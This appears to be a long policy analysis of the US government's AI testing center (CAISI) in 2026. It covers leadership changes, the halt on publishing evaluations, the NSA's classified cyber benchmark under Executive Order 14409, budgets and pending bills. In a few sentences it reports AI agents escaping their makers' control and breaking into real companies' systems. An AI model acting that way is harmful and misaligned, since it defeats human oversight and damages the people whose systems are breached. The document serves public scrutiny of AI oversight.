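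These reasons don't fully explain the difference. The center published its scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, so voluntary access does not rule out publication. CAISI could have downloaded gpt-oss as easily as any DeepSeek model, but appears never to have published a separate evaluation of it.

The administration's instructions fit the pattern better. The Action Plan called for published evaluations of Chinese models, while Lutnick's mission for the center included evaluating American models but did not require it to publish the results. The DeepSeek results were politically useful to Lutnick, whereas officials gain little by announcing that an American company's model can break into browsers.

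CAISI's reports on Chinese models did make American results public, because the center needed something to compare the Chinese models with. The appendix to the GLM-5.2 report, for example, gave the center's score for Mythos Preview on exploit development. Within a week, the institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 gave only an average for the leading American models on ExploitBench, 76 percent. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) noted that the assessment did not name those models. Readers could still see how far Kimi K3 trailed the average, but they could no longer tell which American models scored highest.

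## The testing center in 2026: more access, no published results

In 2026 CAISI gained access to models from more American developers than before but published no separate evaluation of any of them. It also lost two directors between April and July.

### Two directors in one month

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, and four days later the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says officials removed him after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times said some officials attributed the decision to the administration's feud with the company. Transformer reported that hostility to Anthropic was only part of the reason.

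Having worked for a developer can be a fair objection to a candidate. As director, Burns would have judged his former colleagues' models and their competitors'. Agencies usually handle this by recusal, keeping the official out of decisions about the old employer. They have little choice, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at companies that build them. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and Transformer still listed him in the post in July. So the White House seems to have objected to Anthropic in particular, which is awkward for an office that has to test Anthropic's models and its rivals' by the same standard.

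Chris Fall took over later that month. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and served as acting head of its agency for high-risk energy research. Before that he worked at the Office of Naval Research. These accounts show no ties between him and the companies whose models he would test.

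### Five developers and a missing notice

On 5 May NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic continued under renegotiated terms, bringing the total to five developers. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards. On paper, this was much better access than AISI had in 2024, when only two companies took part.

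Meta, which also builds advanced models, was not among the five. NIST did not say how long before a launch the testers would receive a model, or whether a company could stop them from publishing their findings. It described the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. It expected them to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer could ignore a warning without breaking its agreement.

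NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations. Its wording suggests that it counted only work done with the developers, which would leave out the reports on Chinese models. If so, the testing center had published full results for only two of the evaluations, both from 2024. NIST also mentioned tests of advanced, unreleased models, and nobody outside the government and the companies knows what those tests found.

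For a few days CAISI looked likely to run a larger testing program. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering closer oversight of AI, perhaps including advance clearance of new models. The notice then disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation. According to the Journal's sources, White House officials had told the center to take the notice down while they finished an executive order. Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

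Removing the notice did not end the agreements. In July, two people familiar with the center told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing as before. But the removal shows that the White House was already deciding what the public could read about the center a month before it stopped the reports.

### The order to stop publishing

About a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in model evaluations, and the order was a victory for them.

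The Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control the testing. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. Others were upset with him because they thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had been telling officials that CAISI should keep its power, and that week it published a policy blueprint in which it called for giving CAISI more money and responsibilities. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of models, whoever ran it. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was "working closely together".

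The effect on publication is hard to see. CAISI had published its report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 1 May. Its next report, on GLM-5.2, appeared on 17 July, nine days after staff finished the work, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The gap was 11 weeks, compared with 20 weeks between the V4 Pro report and the one before it. Reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. The testing center appears to have published no separate evaluation of an American model since that of o1 in December 2024, so there was no series of such reports to interrupt.

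The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. NDTV's comment in July that the center had revealed little about how it evaluates models was also too broad, since the V4 Pro report explained its statistical method in detail. Both descriptions are accurate for the tests of American models, whose results the center stopped publishing about 18 months before the June order. Encouraged by its new agreements, CAISI may have had reports on those models ready in June, and if so the order stopped them. After the order, the center certainly could no longer decide for itself what to publish.

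### What a testing center gains by publishing

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Outsiders can object to a scoring rule like this only if the testers publish it. Readers could see that the o1 report gave two different scores for the same set of cyber tasks, and that the center had reversed its earlier finding on the cost of DeepSeek's models in the V4 Pro report.

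If the center shows its results only to the developer, the developer is the only outsider who can dispute them. It has an incentive to challenge results that make its model look too dangerous, but none to point out dangers the testers missed. Over many evaluations, private review would correct errors that overstate the danger and leave those that understate it.

A clean result from CAISI reassures only people who trust it to publish bad ones too. It earned some of that trust with its reports on Chinese models, which included findings that suited the administration less well, such as the narrower gap it measured for GLM-5.2. It has no such record for American models from the last two years.

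Other people can also use a published result. A company thinking of running GLM-5.2 on its own servers can check the center's assessment to see how well the model resists hijacking, and a House committee has drawn on the report on GLM-5.3. Someone choosing between two American models has no comparable federal report and must rely mostly on what the developers publish about their own products.

The Pentagon has similarly restricted reports from a much older testing office, which independently reviews new weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how the office removed all its public reports from its website, so readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publishing the reports helps ensure the military fixes dangerous defects.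 Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, said that without them Congress has much less information when deciding what to buy. The office had already lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget.

That comparison is discouraging for anyone who thinks a statute would solve CAISI's problem, because the weapons office, unlike CAISI, is legally required to post its annual reports online.

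### The case for secrecy

A Defense Department official defended the Pentagon's decision by saying that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The same reasoning applies to AI testing. A single report that a model can exploit a certain kind of flaw may be harmless, but a foreign service could combine dozens of them into a guide to which model to use for which attack. Publishing the test questions would also spoil them for later tests.

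Another reason to withhold results is their offensive value. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion piece from August, argues that testing gives the government a "head start on what's coming". If officials learn a month before release that a model can find a new type of software flaw, they can repair government networks first and American hackers can use the same knowledge against other countries, an advantage the government would lose by publishing the result.

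Because access is voluntary, the center has another reason to be cautious about publishing results. A developer may show testers less of its model if it expects the press to report the model's weaknesses.

These are good reasons to delay publication and leave out details, but much weaker reasons never to publish. Once a model is on sale, attackers can try it themselves, and the head start is over. In 2024 AISI published its results 28 days after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out and 13 days after o1 did, and both companies continued to cooperate. The center also weakened the case for withholding results when it published cyber scores for Chinese models in 2026, within weeks of the order to stop. If a score on exploiting Chrome's JavaScript engine were too sensitive to publish, it would be even more so for an open-weight model, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

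Semafor's writer also argued that the government was not hiding much, because the science of testing models was still too young. He said secret safety tests would be unacceptable for drugs and cars, but compared today's models to the dangerous airplanes of the 1920s. His argument works better as a criticism of secrecy, because young methods need outside criticism more than settled ones do, and he described aviation as an industry that became safe through decades of regulation and research.

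In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still not public. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose which companies take part. The original reason for the June halt was that agencies were still putting the executive order into effect. The framework was a large part of that work, so this reason was weaker by the autumn, but no reports on American models appeared.

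### From Fall's resignation to the Super Intelligence Force

Fall resigned in July, about three months after he started. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cited an official who said everyone had understood from the start that the post was interim. NIST had quoted him as "CAISI Director" in May without indicating that the post was interim. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while he looked for a permanent director. In November he still held both jobs.

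That month the White House also started Gold Eagle, a program for federal agencies to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, although finding such flaws in new AI systems had been some of the center's best work.

In August, according to the Associated Press, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. In October Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Lutnick, who is responsible for the center. She said his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years and had not produced "a single responsive document". *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), from the committee's Democrats, does not mention the center. Lofgren gave Lutnick until 6 November to respond,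 but as a member of the minority she could not subpoena him.

By then, reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control had pressured the administration to act. On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised to have "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from breaking into technical systems in unintended ways, the Hindustan Times reported. They also made commitments on internal evaluations and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

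After the accord, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing plays if officials encourage the largest companies to hire their own evaluators. The testing center had by then been doing independent tests for two years. A company can limit what an auditor sees and can replace an auditor it dislikes. It can also refuse government testing, but refusing would be riskier because the government buys its products and can restrict its exports. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises, and the center would be a reasonable choice for the job.

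The same day, Trump's Executive Order 14434 told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in documents other than statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Trump also gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term. NIST last edited its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, presumably to change the title. By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI. Congress had no say in the change because no statute contained the center's old name.

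On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that will coordinate federal AI policy. He chose Jay Clayton, who had been director of national intelligence for two months, to lead it (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Sacks takes part from outside the government.

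The group has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the term began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. According to press reports, the group's charter covers subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible harm of excessive regulation. It also includes civil liberties, which is slight evidence against the complaint that a security framing crowds such matters out. The group will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Executive Order 14110 imposed a reporting duty on developers in 2023, but Trump later revoked the order.

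Two Democratic representatives criticized the initiative. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer doubted that it would lead to concrete protections. For the testing center, the immediate problem was that a group led by an intelligence official would now recommend who should test AI models. Intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating the models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

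### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for the center's budget differ because some include a loan. The Associated Press reported the regular allocation, $10 million a year. Transformer also counted a $10 million loan, split over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. With the loan, the center has about $15 million to spend this year.

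| | Associated Press | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the center | $10 million a year | About $15 million this year |
| What it counts | Regular allocation | Allocation plus half of a two-year loan |
| Compared with UK AISI | About one-eighth | A little over one-sixth |
| Implied UK AISI budget | About $80 million | Just under $90 million |

The last row shows that the two accounts agree, since both imply that the British institute has between $80 million and $90 million a year. The lower American figure is better for long-term planning, because the loan runs out after two years and the center cannot count on another.

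Transformer put UK AISI's staff at more than three times the center's, without giving a headcount for either. UK AISI has almost six times the money, so it can spend a little under twice as much per employee. That matters because testing also requires computing power, contractors and, for uplift studies, human volunteers. If one American employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, which is only a guess, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for those other expenses. Giving an agent ten attempts at every challenge uses roughly ten times as much computing power as giving it one.

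UK AISI also appears to produce more than CAISI. Transformer noted that the developers' documents for the summer's major American releases credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The developers may have left out flaws that CAISI found, and its 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent shows that it can find serious ones. But because CAISI does not publish its results, it cannot correct the impression that it finds less.

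The center's main asset is its technical staff, which Transformer described as among the strongest in Washington. They could earn far more at the companies they test, and the Associated Press reported that some have left.

### Political pressure, or influence at last

In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article did not name. Its sources were two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. A CNA report from October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, describes a more formal change, so the details were probably still unsettled. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

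Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope for such institutions was that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would run them. The events of the spring give the fear some basis. In about three months, the White House removed a director because of his former employer, ordered the center to take down a notice and stopped its reports.

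Others welcome the move because they think officials close to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They point to how little influence it had before. According to Transformer, during the June dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center seems to have tested the model and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities, but people with access to the president settled the matter. Good measurements are of little use if decision-makers don't read them, and a center that answers to the White House at least has a chance of reaching those people.

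Both sides could be right, because the center can have influence without independence. A White House that takes the center's findings seriously may delay a dangerous model because of them and still keep them secret. That might do more to prevent a particular catastrophe than the center did in 2024, when it published careful reports that no official appears to have acted on. The risk arises when a finding is inconvenient. Suppose the center finds that a new model from a company on good terms with the president gives real help with culturing a pathogen. NIST scientists would have no stake beyond the measurement. Presidential advisers would also have to weigh the president's relationship with the company, its share price and the race with China, and the public would never learn which of these decided the case.

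An informal transfer makes this worse because it creates no written order that Congress could question. The commerce secretary remains officially responsible, while instructions may come from advisers who rarely testify before committees.

In November the center had neither a permanent director with technical standing nor a larger budget. The White House would presumably provide both if it wanted the center for its expertise.

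### Two bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House Science Committee worked through the bill in the last week of June. According to Transformer, some lawmakers wanted to authorize more, but a procedural rule blocked their amendments because they exceeded the House Appropriations Committee's current ceiling of $20 million. The $20 million is twice the center's regular allocation but only about $5 million more than it has this year with its loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said the bill would let the center do what it already does, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

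The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within it. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, War or State. They point out that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a leading export. The Energy Department has nuclear expertise and supercomputers, and the War Department knows military threats, but moving the center to either would bring it closer to agencies that classify most of their work. NIST is still the best of these options for publishing results, even though its record in 2026 was poor.

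The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is much more ambitious. It would authorize $100 million for the center, more than the British institute has, and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. The center would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Companies building frontier models would need a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. This would partly answer Koepke's question, because the government would oversee the auditors that companies hire.

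When Transformer described the two bills in mid-July, neither had passed. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft and had not been introduced. Its clause overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats, so it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. An authorization of $100 million would only permit later spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money in another bill. Neither proposal would require developers to submit models to government testers, though a separate bill would make review mandatory.

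A statute would protect the center from a secretary who wanted to close it, but Congress would have to add provisions to protect the director from the White House or to require the center to publish anything. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced.

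## Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's classified cyber benchmark

On 2 June 2026, while Congress was considering a larger role for CAISI, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order put the NSA in charge of a classified test of how well AI models can hack and gave it the job of deciding which models are dangerous enough for the government to see early. It does not mention CAISI, which lost much of its standing that summer.

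### What Trump ordered

Most of the order is about defending computer networks. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen military and civilian systems, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which covers frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to do two things.

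Executive Order 14409 required a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the War Department. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is consulted on section 3 as a whole but is not on that list. NIST, the agency with the most experience of testing unreleased models, therefore has no guaranteed say on the threshold.

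They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners are meant to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In another section, Trump mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The 30 days come before this limited release, and the public release may be weeks or months later.

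Trump ended section 3 by specifying that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models.

### The signing abandoned in May

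The White House had planned a signing for 21 May but cancelled it. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that The Next Web, a technology news site, called "downsized".

Officials had been considering stronger measures at the start of that month. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported on 5 May that Anthropic's Mythos model had helped prompt the White House to weigh a formal review process for AI. The White House wanted to consult a group of experts, which CNN described as a departure from the administration's light-touch approach. There was also talk of clearing new models in advance. The signed order includes neither the expert group nor advance clearance, and its clause against licensing reads like an assurance to people who feared that a voluntary review would become a permit requirement.

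The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. That office has only a few dozen staff and had recently lost some of its AI specialists, so it could hardly have run a testing program. The NSA had the technical staff and secure computers to run one.

### One model's path through the process

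Suppose an American company has trained a model that is much better at hacking than its last one. It plans to give the model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. If the company cooperates at every stage, the process might run like this:

| Date | Step | What the company may decline |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | The company asks whether the model is covered | To ask |
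| Mid-January | NSA staff run the classified benchmark | To supply the model, or a version with reduced safeguards |
| Late January | The NSA's director decides that the model is covered | Nothing, since the decision is the director's |
| 30 January to 1 March | Agencies examine the model | To give access, or to give the full 30 days |
| February | Agencies report a dangerous ability | To fix it or to delay the release |
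| February | The company and officials choose trusted partners | To accept the government's candidates |
| 1 March | The partners receive the model | To have a partner stage at all |
| 1 April | The public receives the model | Not applicable, since no approval is needed |

The company has to make its first choice without knowing the threshold. Biden's 2023 order set the reporting duty at a published number of computing operations, so a company could work out in advance whether it had to report. That number was a crude measure of danger, but anyone could check it. Now the company must guess from its own hacking tests whether the NSA would consider the model covered, and it can avoid finding out by not asking.

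The order also leaves a gap between the first two steps and the fourth. Section 3 provides for early access to covered models, but the NSA can't tell whether a model is covered until it has tested it. The order sets no time for this first round of testing. If the company submits the model in the last week of February, the benchmark alone could use up the time before the partners receive it.

The benchmark's result depends on choices that the company never sees. Suppose the NSA uses 40 hacking tasks and counts a model as covered if it solves at least half. A model that solves 55 percent of such tasks in the long run should be covered, but it would still fall short by chance about one time in five. With 400 tasks, that would happen about one time in fifty.

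The number of attempts matters even more. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving each task on a single attempt solves about 10 percent of the tasks if testers allow one attempt, and about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if they allow ten and count any success. The same model would be far below the threshold in the first case and well above it in the second, so whoever sets the number of attempts partly decides which models are covered.

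If the director decides the model isn't covered, the company can release it as planned. CAISI might still test it under its separate agreement with the company.

A company may be reluctant to hand over a covered model. Trump's order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, along with limits on use, but leaves the details to the framework. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a company would need a separate contract to have any remedy if an agency kept its model for 45 days or used it for an intelligence operation. The Congressional Research Service warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results, and that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

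The order sets no penalty for a company that refuses, though a company might still hesitate to upset a customer as large as the federal government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies in August as pitching safety ideas to keep their federal contracts. That pressure is weaker on a small developer with no government business, which could also build a dangerous model.

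### The August framework and the request for "all" models

The 60 days ended on 1 August, and on Monday 3 August the White House said it had finalized the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. A White House official said the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework's text was still secret a month later.

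The order called for a classified benchmark, so secrecy about the test questions was expected, but it did not call for the framework to be classified. The framework is a voluntary procedure for companies and could be published without revealing any of the tasks. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how long the agencies keep a model, what they may do with it or how they handle a disagreement. In early August, members of Congress complained that the administration's AI strategy was "ad-hoc".

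On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reported that he was describing talks with developers about the voluntary tests. He did not name any companies, confirm that one had given the NSA an unreleased model, or make clear whether the early-access arrangement had begun. Access could mean using a model on the company's servers, installing it in a government-controlled environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. The difference matters because testers cannot safely use classified questions on a company's servers.

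Earlier in August the White House had told leading developers that it was excluding open-weight models from the program, so "all" did not cover them. The NSA can download these models after release, but early testing would be most useful for models like these, which cannot be recalled. The exclusion matters for American companies that publish their weights but not for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer.

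The NSA's budget is secret, so outsiders cannot check a claim by unnamed sources that the agency spends billions of dollars on testing AI. Even $1 billion would be a hundred times the testing center's regular yearly allocation. Such a figure would be easier to believe if it included the computers and models the NSA buys for its own work. Trump's order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service listed the benchmark's resources among the matters he had left unclear.

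### Biology and chemistry stay with the smaller office

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would fall below the threshold, and nothing in section 3 would give the government an early look at it.

Neither Trump's order nor the public text of his 5 June memorandum assigns biological or chemical testing to anyone. By default, those tests remain with CAISI, with whatever help it can get from other agencies. CAISI's May agreements with developers are broad enough to include biology, but Gold said the companies were sharing their models to curb cybersecurity threats and did not mention biological or chemical tests.

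Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the large technology companies. CAISI has the more expensive job despite its smaller budget, because an uplift study in biology takes volunteers and months of work, whereas a hacking test can run automatically, thousands of times, on a simulated network.

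There are reasonable arguments for starting with cyber. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was describing Mythos as far ahead of other models at cybersecurity and would not release it to the public, so officials faced a danger they could already measure. The NSA also has deep expertise in hacking but no publicly known expertise in virology. These arguments support giving the cyber tests to the NSA, but they do not explain why the order has no parallel process, run by the Energy Department or another agency with the right scientists, for biological and chemical weapons.

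There is also no sign that the benchmark measures propensity as well as capability, although Stanciuc noted that the framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems.

### An agency that sets the test, marks it and wants the product

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the NSA's director both the power to set the standard and the final decision on whether a model meets it. The order's text plainly gives the director the first power. The second is a reasonable inference, because Trump did not specify which official answers a developer's question about its own model. If this reading is right, no outside expert could catch a mistake. The NSA could use too few tasks, as in the example above, and neither the developer nor the public could point it out.

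The NSA also wants to use these models. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyber operations. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, Rudd set up a task force across both organizations to work out how to run commercial models safely on their most secret networks. The NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the task force's technical expertise. In September the agency's cybersecurity chief said AI would do tasks that take analysts days or weeks "much faster", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Kosiba had discussed both wider adoption of AI and the testing program at a single event.

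This overlap has benefits. People who use a model for real hacking learn things about it that a benchmark would miss, and an agency that depends on a model has good reason to check whether it is reliable.

The conflict of interest could bias the NSA's testing in either direction. Wanting early access gives an agency a reason to set the threshold low so that more models are covered, while depending on one company's model gives it a reason to avoid a dispute with that company over the model's dangers. Such a dispute had already affected the NSA in June, when it reportedly lost the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of the government's own export restrictions (San Diego Sun's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, relaying the New York Times). The agency might also be tempted to keep quiet about a type of attack that a model had discovered, because it could use the attack against foreign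 networks. No public evidence shows that any of this has affected a test result, but the secrecy of the process would make such evidence hard to find.

The federation proposes putting an assessor between the developers and the agencies that decide. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from the federally funded research and development centers, which are private, nonprofit or university-run laboratories under long-term government contracts. The federation suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and staff who already know the subject. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as officials do in FedRAMP, where outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies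 may use them.

This would probably improve the quality of the tests. A second team could rerun a benchmark and point out, for example, that the score depends on the number of attempts. But these centers are more independent of the companies than of the government. The federation counts their working relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, yet a laboratory whose main customer is the Defense Department may hesitate to tell the NSA that its test is poor. The centers' reports would also be classified, so the public would learn nothing more. The federation also concedes that an extra assessor takes time, and the access period is 30 days at most.

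The federation's other, much less costly proposal would have NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on the function each organization performs. The order has no such criteria, although early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to any bank or security company. Published criteria would let a rural utility see whether it qualified and make it harder for officials to favor companies they like.

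Keeping the threshold classified is easier to defend than leaving it unchecked. Publishing the benchmark's tasks would spoil them for later tests, a problem CAISI's tests share, and some tasks may involve unpatched software flaws. Publishing the threshold would show foreign intelligence services what level of attack the NSA considers dangerous, and so perhaps what it can already defend against. Developers who knew the threshold could keep a model's score just below it, for instance by submitting the model with poor tools or strong filters. A secret threshold is also easier to raise or lower as models improve.

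These reasons for secrecy apply mainly to the tasks and the precise score. The NSA could describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a defended company network without human help, while revealing very little to an adversary. It could also publish how many models it has tested and how many it has found to be covered. CAISI and UK AISI published much more specific information about Kimi K3 in July. A developer could use the description to decide whether to come forward, and Congress could use the counts to judge whether the voluntary system was working.

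### What the developers disclosed in December

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and stored files secret. American AI companies had recently told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies but did not identify the affected systems (The Paypers, 2026). The agencies concluded that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to obtain similar AI capabilities and called for faster upgrades.

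In a more urgent notice the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both future quantum computers and ordinary ones. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance directed operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that operators should isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. Delay is risky because spies can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have the means. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others publicly supported the upgrades.

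Outsiders could not tell how serious the discoveries were. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption two days earlier, but an American official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different finding and declined to name the companies involved (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, said such a statement from the agency was "not business as usual". Joseph Hall of Quantum Secure Encryption, a company with an interest in selling upgrades, thought the government was pointing to the speed of mathematical progress, not claiming that encryption had been broken.

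This is the clearest public case so far of private information from AI developers leading to a federal security decision. The companies came forward voluntarily, the agencies checked the claims with them, and network operators received instructions. But none of the accounts mentions the classified benchmark, and the developers appear to have made the discoveries themselves, so the episode is better evidence for voluntary disclosure than for NSA testing. Finding a new mathematical weakness in a cipher is also a different skill from breaking into a server, and only people with clearances know whether the NSA's benchmark counts it as an "advanced cyber capability".

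Confiding in the NSA was a delicate choice for the companies, because the agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. A weakness in a widely used cipher is useful for both jobs as long as few people know about it. In this case, the agency chose to warn operators in its December notice, at least about the weaknesses it was willing to mention.

### A bill to make the review mandatory

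The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would turn the voluntary arrangement into a duty. It differs from the executive order in these respects:

| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reviewer | NSA, with other agencies | NSA |
| Time | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, plus a further 30 |
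| Hazards | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological |
| Legal force | A president can revoke it alone | Only Congress could repeal it |

The bill would remove almost every opportunity to decline in the hypothetical case above. It would address two of the concerns the Congressional Research Service raised about the order in July, that major developers might not take part and that the criteria might be too narrow. It would also cover the hypothetical model that is poor at hacking but good at virology. The bill's four hazards do not include loss of control.

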